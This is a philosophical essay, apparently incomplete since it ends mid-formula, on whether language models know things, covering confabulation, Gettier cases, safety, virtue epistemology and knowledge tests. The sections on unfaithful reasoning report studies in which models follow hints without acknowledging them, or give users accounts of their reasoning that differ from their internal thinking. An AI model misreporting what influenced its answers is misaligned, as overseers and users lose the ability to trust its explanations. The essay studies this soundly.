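Good evidence raised the model's confidence, and half as much evidence raised it less. But irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference, lowered confidence on the science questions slightly more than conflicting evidence did. Coincidental evidence raised the share of right science answers from 73% to 88%, so the model was using it. Kim and colleagues conclude that models handle unreliable evidence badly. The figures also allow a more favourable interpretation, since GPT-4o's confidence did not rise when it took an answer from someone's guess.

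In a separate test, the researchers always supplied the right answer but varied the quality of the evidence, such as by attributing it to a respected authority or to an anonymous post. Stronger evidence raised stated confidence but did not always increase the number of right answers.

The comparison with the Bayesian rules is inexact because the model stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If conflicting evidence changed the answer, the confidence before and after concerned different hypotheses. Newer models may also do better. But on the causal account of basing, the results are evidence that the model's answers partly depended on the evidence it was given.

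### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two processes run side by side:

1. One estimates the size of the answer and arrives at something near 92.
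2. The other works out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15.

Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

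The schoolbook method is a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95, but on the causal account it was not the model's reason. This alone does not show that the answer was unjustified, because internalists require access to one's evidence, not to the mechanism that processes it. People who recognise a maple tree can't describe what their visual system did, but they may still be able to point to the leaves. Unlike them, the model confidently gave a false account of its method.

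The prompt had also asked for a one-word answer, so the model wrote its explanation only afterwards. A model that writes out its steps first can use them to reach its answer, and Anthropic found that Claude sometimes does. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote out a calculation, and features for the square root of 64 were active inside it. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find steps that led there.

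### Reasons that models leave out

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, rewording it or inserting mistakes. The effect on the final answer varied greatly from task to task. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is changed, the model probably did not base its answer on that reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right. Some models performed better after training on nonsensical steps.

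In another test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

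*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained affected this rate more than its size did. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that came from the user's opinion (53.9%).

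Many of these models produce a long stretch of "thinking" before the answer that users see. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking but only about 28.6% of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had led to a wrong answer. The thinking and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. So a model may have acknowledged the influence in its thinking and then given the user a different account.

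These percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also vary with the type of hint. In another study he cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

The experiments also count only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so they do not show how often written reasoning misleads in ordinary use. But they show that a model's plausible argument for an answer, such as ChatGPT's defence of the Velvet Underground, is weak evidence that the argument produced the answer. If a user asks why Ulaanbaatar is the capital, a model may mention its parliament and foreign embassies. Those are good reasons, but the model would probably have named the city without them.

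### People make up reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen based on the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the researchers asked about position, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had affected their choice.

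Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation of one's own behaviour while believing it. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 looks similar. People who confabulate still have reasons for many of their beliefs, so a few false explanations from a model don't show that it never has reasons for its answers. They do count against the particular answers involved. The shoppers had no good reason to think the pair on the right was the best, and a model that picks an answer because of a misleading hint has no good reason for it either.

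People can often report their reasons correctly, so it matters whether models can ever detect what is going on inside them. One relevant ability is knowing whether they know an answer. Young cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models can predict fairly well whether they will answer a question correctly. This is the closest thing to the confidence people feel when they remember a fact. But a model could also make these predictions from the question alone, since some kinds of questions, such as those about capital cities, are usually easy.

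Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to rule out such clues in 2025. He identified the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In some of those trials it reported the injection before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

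In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for choosing it. The model was apparently checking the word against its own earlier state, which is a limited form of the access internalists want. The same experiment produced confabulation because Lindsey had planted the state it checked.

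### A proof nobody had written

When a model names a capital city, it is hard to separate the model's own reasons from what its training text contained. This is easier with a mathematical result from November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, written by their AI systems, that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in the late 1970s.

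As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the conjecture can be stated using two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, or matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix A with entries aᵢⱼ, they are

DET(A) = Σ_σ sgn(σ) · Π aᵢ,σ(i) and PERM(A) = Σ_σ Π aᵢ,σ(i).

Each term multiplies n entries, one from every row and column, and σ runs over all the ways of choosing them. The determinant and the permanent differ only in the factor sgn(σ), which is +1 or −1. Shortcuts let us compute the determinant in a number of steps that grows only like a power of n. Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent using only additions and multiplications.

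Anthropic's proof shows that for large n, the number of operations must be at least

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)),

for some constant c greater than zero. With logarithms to base 2, any power nᵏ equals 2^(k · log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) is log n multiplied by (log n)^(1/3), and (log n)^(1/3) grows without limit, the bound eventually exceeds nᵏ for every k. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI's proof has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker bound. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from the ones before it.

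*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude discovered the proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

Claude could have come to believe that VP ≠ VNP through testimony, because most experts already expected it to be true. Mathematicians can be confident of a claim long before anyone proves it. Aaronson, for example, puts his confidence that P ≠ NP, a related, still unproved conjecture, at 96%. But nobody could have told Claude that the bound with exponent 4/3 holds, because nobody had proved it.

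The proof is a public justification, so anyone who follows it has a reason to accept the theorem. But it is not necessarily Claude's reason, since a printing press can also produce a proof. The addition example gives another reason for doubt, because Claude's account of carrying the 1 would prove that 36 + 59 = 95, even though Claude reached the answer another way.

Claude can get a two-digit sum right by combining an estimate with a last digit, but the only known way to reach the new theorem's bound is to prove it. The two companies' systems arrived at different exponents through arguments that differ in detail, which suggests that each system's conclusion depended on its own argument. On the causal account, this is strong evidence that Claude based the result on the proof. Researchers could test this further by giving the model a version of the proof with a false early step and checking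 whether it withdraws the theorem.

Someone who accepts Boghossian's condition will also ask whether Claude took each step to support the next. If a model rewrites a step because it notices that the conclusion does not follow, it is at least responding to whether the steps support the conclusion. If it changes steps at random until Lean accepts them, its reason for confidence is Lean's verdict, much as a shopkeeper may trust a total because the till produced it. Even then, the model would have evidence that an internalist could recognise, because the verdict would appear as text in its context.

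Claude might write a proof without understanding it, but a person might too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult proof as a graduate student in 1985. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous theorems and trusts the people who have read the proofs. If Fortnow was justified in believing the theorem whose steps he had checked, lacking intuition would not prevent Claude from being justified too.

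A proof can also give more than one thinker a reason to believe its conclusion. Aaronson describes another result from the same week, a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Its three human authors wrote that AI generated the main ideas and that they then verified and simplified the work. The proof gives them a reason to believe the result because they followed it, regardless of who thought of it first.

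Claude may keep its reason only briefly. The proof was in its context while it worked, but not in its weights. In a new conversation, the same model would not remember finding the proof, and would not have it unless someone supplied the paper. A mathematician who forgets the details of a proof usually remembers having had one. If developers later include the paper in another model's training text, that model may be able to state the theorem at once, but on much the same grounds as it says "Ulaanbaatar".

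## Which definitions of knowledge does a model satisfy?

Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can have a true, well-founded belief that isn't knowledge because it is true by luck. The same could happen to a language model, even if it has beliefs and good grounds for them. Philosophers have since proposed several conditions to exclude luck, and a model's answer can meet some of them but not others.

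### A Gettier case for a model

Suppose that after a model finishes training, the Mongolian parliament moves the capital to Karakorum, then moves it back a year later. Nobody has retrained the model, and it has no search tool. A user then asks for the capital of Mongolia, and the model answers "Ulaanbaatar".

The answer is true, and the model has the same grounds for it as before, since it learned the name from many accurate texts. But for a year the same answer, from the same weights, was false. It is true today only because parliament reversed its decision, and the model has no information about either decision. Bertrand Russell described a similar case, in which a person reads the time from a stopped clock and happens to look when it is right.

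The story of the moved capital follows a recipe that the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski published in 1994. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she starts with a justified but false belief, such as the model's answer while Karakorum was the capital, then changes the story so that the belief becomes true by luck. She argued that this recipe produces a counterexample to any definition that adds an independent condition to justified true belief, unless the new condition guarantees truth.

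An early proposal was that people know something only if they did not infer it from a falsehood. This rules out the belief of Gettier's Smith, who relied on the false claim that Jones would get the job, but the model does not seem to infer the capital from anything. Another proposal is that the fact has to cause the belief. This rules out the model's lucky answer, because the model's training text was written during the city's earlier period as capital.

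Goldman's 1976 case of the fake barns shows why a causal link is not enough for knowledge. Henry is driving through a county full of fake barns, which look real from the road, and happens to look at the only real one. The barn causes his true belief that he is looking at a barn, but many philosophers think he does not know it. A model with a search tool could be in the same position if pranksters filled the web with pages that name the wrong capital and the tool happened to return the only correct page.

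Luck can also enter when AI systems pass information to one another. One program might send another a request to look up the capital, and the second program might guess instead. If the first program files the guess as a search result and the guess is right, a model that later reads the file gets a true answer from what looks like a good source. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common designs don't clearly separate what a system has observed from what it has generated, and calls the result "an architectural form of the Gettier problem".

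### Would the answer change if the fact did?

In 1981 the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that someone who uses a method M knows P only if

if P were false, they would not believe P by method M.

Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. To apply it, they usually imagine a situation in which P is false but which is otherwise as much like the actual one as possible. In the story of the moved capital, parliament would probably have left the capital in Karakorum. The model would still have answered "Ulaanbaatar", so by Nozick's condition it does not know that P.

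The ordinary case, in which the capital never moved, is harder to judge. If Mongolia had chosen another capital long ago, writers would have named that city and the model would have learned that it was the capital. If Mongolia had moved its capital last week, the model would still answer "Ulaanbaatar". Whether the model's belief is sensitive depends on which of these situations is more like the actual one.

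According to Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, corrections that people made before training can shape a model's answers through the training text, but a later change can reach those answers only through a live source such as a search tool. People can also be unaware of a change, but they usually hear about it eventually. Even an earlier change reaches the model only if writers report it, and false reports can have much the same effect as true ones, as Slocum and colleagues showed with invented documents.

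Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. One reason is that it implies George, who can see his hands, knows he has hands but does not know that he isn't a handless man deceived by a demon. If he were, he would still believe he wasn't. Under this requirement, a model might similarly know that Ulaanbaatar is Mongolia's capital without knowing that forgers haven't replaced the real capital's name with "Ulaanbaatar" in every text.

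Nozick accepted this kind of result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that he had to deny closure, the principle that someone who knows P, and knows that P entails Q, also knows Q. He also conceded that his condition does not work for truths that could not have been false. The condition therefore cannot help decide whether a model knows that 36 + 59 = 95, or Claude knows that VP and VNP are different.

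### Could the model easily have been wrong?

Many philosophers who reject sensitivity prefer a condition called safety. Timothy Williamson writes that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Ernest Sosa's 1999 version reverses Nozick's condition, requiring that if the person were to believe P, P would be true. Only situations close to the actual one count, so George can know that no demon is deceiving him, provided he was never at risk of meeting one.

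The ordinary answer "Ulaanbaatar" does well by this standard, because capitals rarely move and many texts agree on this one. The answer in the story of the moved capital is unsafe, because it would have been false if parliament had taken another month to change its mind. The answer from the only accurate page is also unsafe, because the search tool could easily have returned a different page.

Safety is easier to test in a model than in a person. Researchers can ask the same model the same question a thousand times, with different random draws and wordings. If the model made up someone's birthday and happened to be right, most other runs will probably give other dates.

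Those other runs do not violate the condition as Sosa stated it, because they show the model giving a *different* date, not believing the original date when it is false. Duncan Pritchard, another defender of safety, has an extended version that covers such cases by also requiring that the method not easily produce false beliefs in other propositions. He designed it for mathematics, where a correct belief could not have been false but a bad method could easily have led to another, false belief.

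Defenders of safety also disagree about how much error to allow. Suppose a model names Ulaanbaatar in 998 runs and Karakorum in two runs with odd wordings. Williamson and Sosa allow no errors in close situations, so if the odd wordings count as close, the model does not know. Pritchard allows a few errors in situations that are fairly close but not very close. None of them gives an exact measure of closeness, and Williamson thinks people may sometimes have to decide whether someone knows before they can decide which cases are close enough to count. Researchers who use safety as a test will therefore have to choose which wordings count as close and defend their choice.

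### Skill and luck

Sosa later developed a different account, in which knowledge is a kind of skilled performance. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots skilfully, and apt if it hits the target *because* of the archer's skill. Sosa defines knowledge as apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's skill. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, for example if it hits the target only because one gust of wind blew the arrow off course and another blew it back.

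A model's relevant skill is its ability to retain and recall information from accurate texts. In the ordinary case, that skill explains why the model gets the capital right. In the story of the moved capital, it explains why the model answers "Ulaanbaatar" but not why the answer is true. Parliament's second vote plays the same role as the second gust of wind. Reynolds gives an example of a model with no relevant skill, which produces a reference to a book or article only because it looks like a typical reference. The reference may be correct, but the way the model produced it gives little reason to think so.

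Sosa accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, since Henry's eyesight is good and led him to the truth. By the same reasoning, a model that read the only honest page could know the capital. To make his verdict on Henry more acceptable, Sosa distinguishes two levels of knowledge in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). Animal knowledge is apt belief. Reflective knowledge also requires, roughly, a sound view of whether one's belief is apt, and Henry lacks that because he doesn't know the county is full of fakes.

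In *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa tells Marshall that animal knowledge can be like a long shot that the huntress Diana takes in the dark while drunk. She may be skilled enough to hit the target, but she chose the shot badly. A model similarly has to choose whether to answer a question or admit that it does not know. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested on obscure facts often guessed when they should have declined. Some of their correct answers may have been apt, meaning correct through skill, but the models showed little of the judgement that reflective knowledge requires. A model comes closer to reflective knowledge if it names capitals but declines to guess birthdays.

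Zagzebski's own account is more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, she argues that knowledge is true belief arising from acts of intellectual virtue. These virtues are character traits that aim at truth, not just reliable abilities. In one of her examples, a conscientious judge convicts the wrong man because of fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man after all. The judge acts well, but that isn't why the right man goes to prison.

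To meet Zagzebski's standard, a model would have to answer "Ulaanbaatar" out of something like concern for the truth. Post-training rewards answers that people approve of, and people usually approve of the right capital, so this answer alone does not show whether the model aims at truth or approval. To find out, researchers would have to look at cases where the true answer differs from the one people approve of.

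### Right action, wrong explanation

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) applied these ideas to an experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In one task, the model tried to make ten small programs run faster. For each program, it received a few measurements of the processor's activity, proposed a reason the program was slow, and chose one of 12 changes to how the computer would run the code. It then received new measurements and tried again, up to ten times.

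The model's changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. For one program, it recommended processing several numbers at once to reduce cache misses, which are delays when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed from 22.17%.

In a second task, the model adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network. It could observe the network's errors directly, and the pattern reversed. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. At one point it correctly worked out why training had become unstable and chose a remedy, but the network's error then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

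Chacón Sartori calls the successes in the first task epistemic luck and, in Sosa's terms, accurate but not apt. This conclusion may be premature. The model claimed that the change would speed up the program and that it would do so by reducing cache misses. The second claim was false, so the model did not know it. Whether the model knew the first depends on why it recommended the change. If it inferred the first claim from the second, this is much like Gettier's original case.

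But the model may have recommended the change because programmers have used it successfully on similar code for decades. Chacón Sartori suggests that such rules of thumb explain the successes. If so, the model may have succeeded through skill, even though its explanation is wrong. An experienced carpenter who cannot explain why a cut works is not lucky when it does, although a good carpenter would admit to not knowing why. The experiment is better evidence that the model did not know *why* its changes worked than that it did not know *that* they would.

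The figures also have limits. An explanation counted as right if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. The gain in the cache example was at most about 1.3%. The 72% may depend heavily on the set-up, because when Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier attempts the model could see, the model's changes helped on average only 33.3% of the time with five attempts and 20% with ten. Letting the models reason for longer reduced mismatches between action and explanation from 50% to 20% but did not make the programs any faster.

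### Knowledge without a definition

After decades of failed repairs to the traditional definition, Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that the search for a definition was a mistake. Most concepts cannot be defined in simpler terms, and he thinks knowledge is too basic to be an exception. He still holds that knowledge has to be safe, though he does not treat safety as part of a definition, so he can agree that the model in the story of the moved capital does not know.

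Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is exactly what they know. On this view, we determine a model's evidence from what it knows, rather than first looking for its evidence for "Ulaanbaatar". If the model knows that Ulaanbaatar is Mongolia's capital, that fact is part of its evidence, and the model can use it to support other conclusions, such as that foreign embassies are probably there.

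This approach gives researchers no checklist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for it rests mainly on how much it helps to explain. For models, the question would be whether saying that they know things explains their behaviour better than saying only that they have true beliefs.

### Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals?

In 2024, Fierro and colleagues turned five definitions of knowledge into tests for language models. They named a philosopher as the source of each:

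- **True belief (Crispin Sartwell).** The claim is true and the model is confident of it. The model also believes everything that follows from the claim, and nothing that implies that it is false.
- **Justified true belief (Nozick).** The claim is true, the model is confident of it, and people can at least partly interpret the model's justification for it.
- **Basic knowledge (Williamson).** The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank".
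- **Virtue (Zagzebski).** The claim is true, and the model believes it only out of concern for the truth.
- **Prediction (J.L. Austin).** The model is probably right about the claim and about its relevant consequences.

Some of these labels are loose. Nozick is known for sensitivity, which he proposed as an alternative to justification. Fierro and colleagues describe Gettier's paper as a challenge to Nozick's definition, but it appeared 18 years before Nozick's account. They also call Williamson a relativist, meaning someone who thinks truth depends on the agent, but he is not one. His view that knowledge is basic also doesn't imply that a mind keeps known sentences in a special store. The tests are still useful if we judge them separately from the labels.

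To show how the definitions differ, the researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, some questions about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs. The results were as follows:

- It failed the true-belief test, because if platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not, platypuses are not mammals.
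- It passed the justification test. When the researchers asked it to explain step by step, it defined a mammal and correctly described how platypuses fit the definition.
- It passed the prediction test, because it is true of most mammals that they do not lay eggs.

Fierro and colleagues did not give a result for the other two definitions. If a model's knowledge bank contains whatever the model states, the model passes the basic-knowledge test automatically, so they advise against using that definition. For the virtue definition, they suggest tracing an answer to its sources in the training text and using a probe to test whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable text.

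It is unclear whether the model failed, because "Mammals do not lay eggs" contradicts its other answers only if it means that no mammal lays eggs. It could be a generalization like "birds fly", which most people accept although they know that penguins don't. In its step-by-step explanation, the same model wrote that monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, are mammals that lay eggs. The pass on justification is also uncertain, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 showed. Llama-3-8B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the test is more useful for comparing definitions than for judging what models know now.

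### Is full consistency a fair demand?

To know a claim under the true-belief definition, a model must believe everything that follows from it. Sartwell argued only that nobody can hold a belief without holding related ones, which he used to explain why a lucky guess is not a belief. By the definition's stricter standard, nobody knows the basic axioms of arithmetic, because nobody believes every theorem that follows from them, including those no one has thought of yet.

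The ban on contradictions is just as severe. In standard logic, contradictory claims together imply every other claim. If "mammals do not lay eggs" allows no exceptions, Llama-3's answers about platypuses contradict each other, so together they imply that Ulaanbaatar is not the capital of Mongolia. The platypus test treats the model as believing the combination of its separate answers, and by that reasoning the model does not know the capital of Mongolia or anything else. The ban would also mean that a person with contradictory beliefs about bus timetables knows nothing.

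Even a careful thinker can end up with beliefs that cannot all be true. Suppose a historian makes 1,000 unrelated claims in a book, each with a 99% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

If being 99% sure is enough for belief, the historian should believe each claim and also believe that the book contains a mistake. Some philosophers conclude that belief requires more than high probability, but few would say that the historian knows none of the claims in the book.

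A less demanding approach is to measure how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

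γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x),

where x ranges over the other claims that the model does not reject, and t is the threshold for belief. If P stays above the threshold given 80 out of 100 such claims, its stability is 0.8.

They estimated these probabilities with probes in 12 models, using sentences of the form "Given x, P". The models' probabilities were seldom perfectly consistent with one another, but small adjustments were usually enough to make them so. Average stability was typically about 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

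The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs to which a model gave similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This suggests that stability reflects how a belief will behave, and not only how the researchers phrased their sentences. But the threshold for belief can be as low as about one third, far below what most people would require, because it comes from a probe that sorts claims into true, false and neither.

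The prediction definition is also more reasonable than full consistency, because it considers only relevant consequences and allows some mistakes. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the model should believe a given consequence with probability above 0.95. If a model names Ulaanbaatar as Mongolia's capital but sends a diplomat to Karakorum to meet the Mongolian government, that mistake counts against its knowing the capital, while a mistake about egg-laying mammals would not.

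### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They asked how far each respondent agreed with informal versions of the five definitions:

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
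| Basic knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The philosophers surveyed liked the virtue definition best, although it is one of the hardest to test in a model. The informal version of the true-belief definition left out the requirement of full consistency, so the survey does not show how many people would accept that requirement.

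The researchers then asked whether language models have knowledge now and whether they could in theory. The remaining respondents were undecided, thought the question unclear or gave another answer.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Can they have it in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

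Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. That question covered animals as well as machines, which may be why fewer people said no. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and personal contacts, and 11% of the philosophers is only about six people. They were judging the models of 2024. Some of the disagreement may be about the word "know", since the two groups preferred different definitions. But each group also answered differently about models "now" and models "in theory", so some respondents evidently thought the models of the time lacked something later ones could have.

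### How to test each account

The last column of this table covers the ordinary case, in which the capital of Mongolia has not moved. It assumes that the model believes its answer.

| Account | What it requires besides true belief | What would test it | Does the model know the capital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consistency | Believing everything that follows, and nothing that conflicts | Ask about consequences and look for contradictions | No, but nor does anyone else |
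| Justified true belief | Good grounds | Measure reliability, or change the evidence and see whether the answer changes | Yes for reliabilists, disputed for internalists |
| Sensitivity | Not believing it if it were false | Change the fact before and after training | Depends on which change is more relevant |
| Safety | Not being easily wrong in similar cases | Repeat and reword the question many times | Probably |
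| Animal knowledge | Being right because of skill | Find out which mechanism produced the answer and how well it works | Probably |
| Reflective knowledge | A sound view of one's own skill as well | See whether the model declines questions it would get wrong | Unclear, and likely to vary between models |
| Zagzebski's virtue | Concern for the truth | Use questions where the true answer and the popular one differ | Unknown |
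| Knowledge as basic | Safety, but no complete list of conditions | See whether attributing knowledge explains behaviour better than attributing true belief | Unknown |
| Prediction | Being right about most relevant consequences | Ask a range of related questions | Probably |

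## Is a language model the kind of thing that can know?

Anyone who applies these tests to a language model assumes that it is the kind of thing that could pass them. Some philosophers deny this because they regard a model as a tool and think that tools know nothing, however well they work. Others accept that something in or around a model might know the capital of Mongolia, but disagree about whether that is the file of weights, a single conversation, the character that the text expresses, or the whole system, including its search tools.

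### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2024), Yale psychologist Ilker Yildirim and Yale philosopher L.A. Paul grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by using word prediction as an instrument. They ask how this relates to "worldly knowledge", the ordinary kind that people have.

In a preprint of the same article, Yildirim and Paul (2023) defined instrumental knowledge as the ability to give relevant and mostly true answers to a suitably wide range of prompts. They suggested that models acquire it by learning to recognise tasks. For example, "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") often comes before a summary in online text, so a network that predicts such text well has to detect that the task is now to summarise. A network could learn to translate in a similar way, from sentences that appear next to their translations,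 while learning very little about the things the sentences describe.

Worldly knowledge also requires a mental model of how things are. People know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they can work out how the objects would move. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which was easier, and it chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten. They suggest that it may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were. Two prompts to a 2023 model are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but this is a good kind of test because changing the words for the objects doesn't change the right answer.

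Knowing a capital takes much less of a mental model. Someone who has memorised "Ulaanbaatar" for a quiz may be unable to picture anything about the city, and her knowledge is barely more worldly than a language model's. Yildirim and Paul can accept this because they treat worldly knowledge as a matter of degree. They point out that detailed mental models take effort to use and that rough ones are good enough for most tasks. They expect language models to have mainly instrumental knowledge and only limited worldly knowledge. They also admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover the causal structure of the world, though they think the Othello experiments make the leap more realistic.

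### The map and the abacus

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in their 2024 reply *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject both kinds of knowledge for models. They compare a language model to a map, which "does not know the way home", and to an abacus, which is not clever at arithmetic. People use these tools for their own purposes, such as getting somewhere or working out what they owe, and the tools have no such purposes themselves. Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue that ChatGPT likewise performs people's tasks and none of its own, and that its answers are true and relevant only by people's standards.

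They accuse Yildirim and Paul of taking three leaps of faith:

1. They treat a model of something as if it could become the thing it models. Engineers designed ChatGPT to seem like a person who writes, so it is no surprise that it does, and this is no evidence that it is one.
2. They assume that detecting statistical patterns can supply knowledge of causes.
3. They treat language models as agents, that is, as things that act. Goddu and colleagues hold that models are not agents, and so cannot do or know anything.

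This view can explain how people learn from models. A nurse learns a patient's temperature from a thermometer that knows nothing. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with chatbots as make-believe and connects learning from them with learning from scientific instruments. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* presents the more radical view that a model's sentences have no literal meaning, because the model lacks the right intentions, but that readers can still gain knowledge from them. So if a user learns the capital of Mongolia by asking a model, it does not follow that the model knew it.

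But something can be useful to others and still know things. A charity trains a guide dog for a blind person's benefit, and the dog may still know the way home. To exclude the model without excluding the dog, Goddu and colleagues need another difference between the two. They stress that people, as living, social beings, learn by making changes they need and want to make, and a dog has needs too. But having needs is not among the traditional conditions for knowledge. A person who had stopped wanting anything would presumably still know what the capital of Mongolia is.

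A running model also does more with its information than a map does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it combined an internal representation of Texas with a request for a capital, whereas the reader of a map has to do all such work. The comparison with a map fits a file of weights on a disk much better than a running model.

*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) uses the name "Justaism" for dismissing models as "just" some simple thing without specifying which capacity they lack. The paper exempts critics who offer a substantive theoretical argument, such as Searle's. By this standard, the map and the abacus are only illustrations, and the case against models has to rest on Goddu and colleagues' claim that models lack agency and a grasp of causes.

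### Coloured lights on a wall

Goddu and colleagues distinguish predicting events from understanding what causes them. In their example, lights repeatedly appear on a wall in the order green, yellow, red. Someone watching can predict that green will follow red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the lights, or what would make them stop.

A small addition to the example makes the point precise. Suppose that a hidden projector could produce the same pattern. Whether the source is the traffic light or the projector,

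P(green next | green, yellow, red) ≈ 1.

The two explanations differ only about what would happen if someone interfered. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work Goddu and colleagues cite, writes do(x) for a deliberate change of this kind. If the traffic light is the source, then

P(colours continue | do(switch off the traffic light)) = 0,

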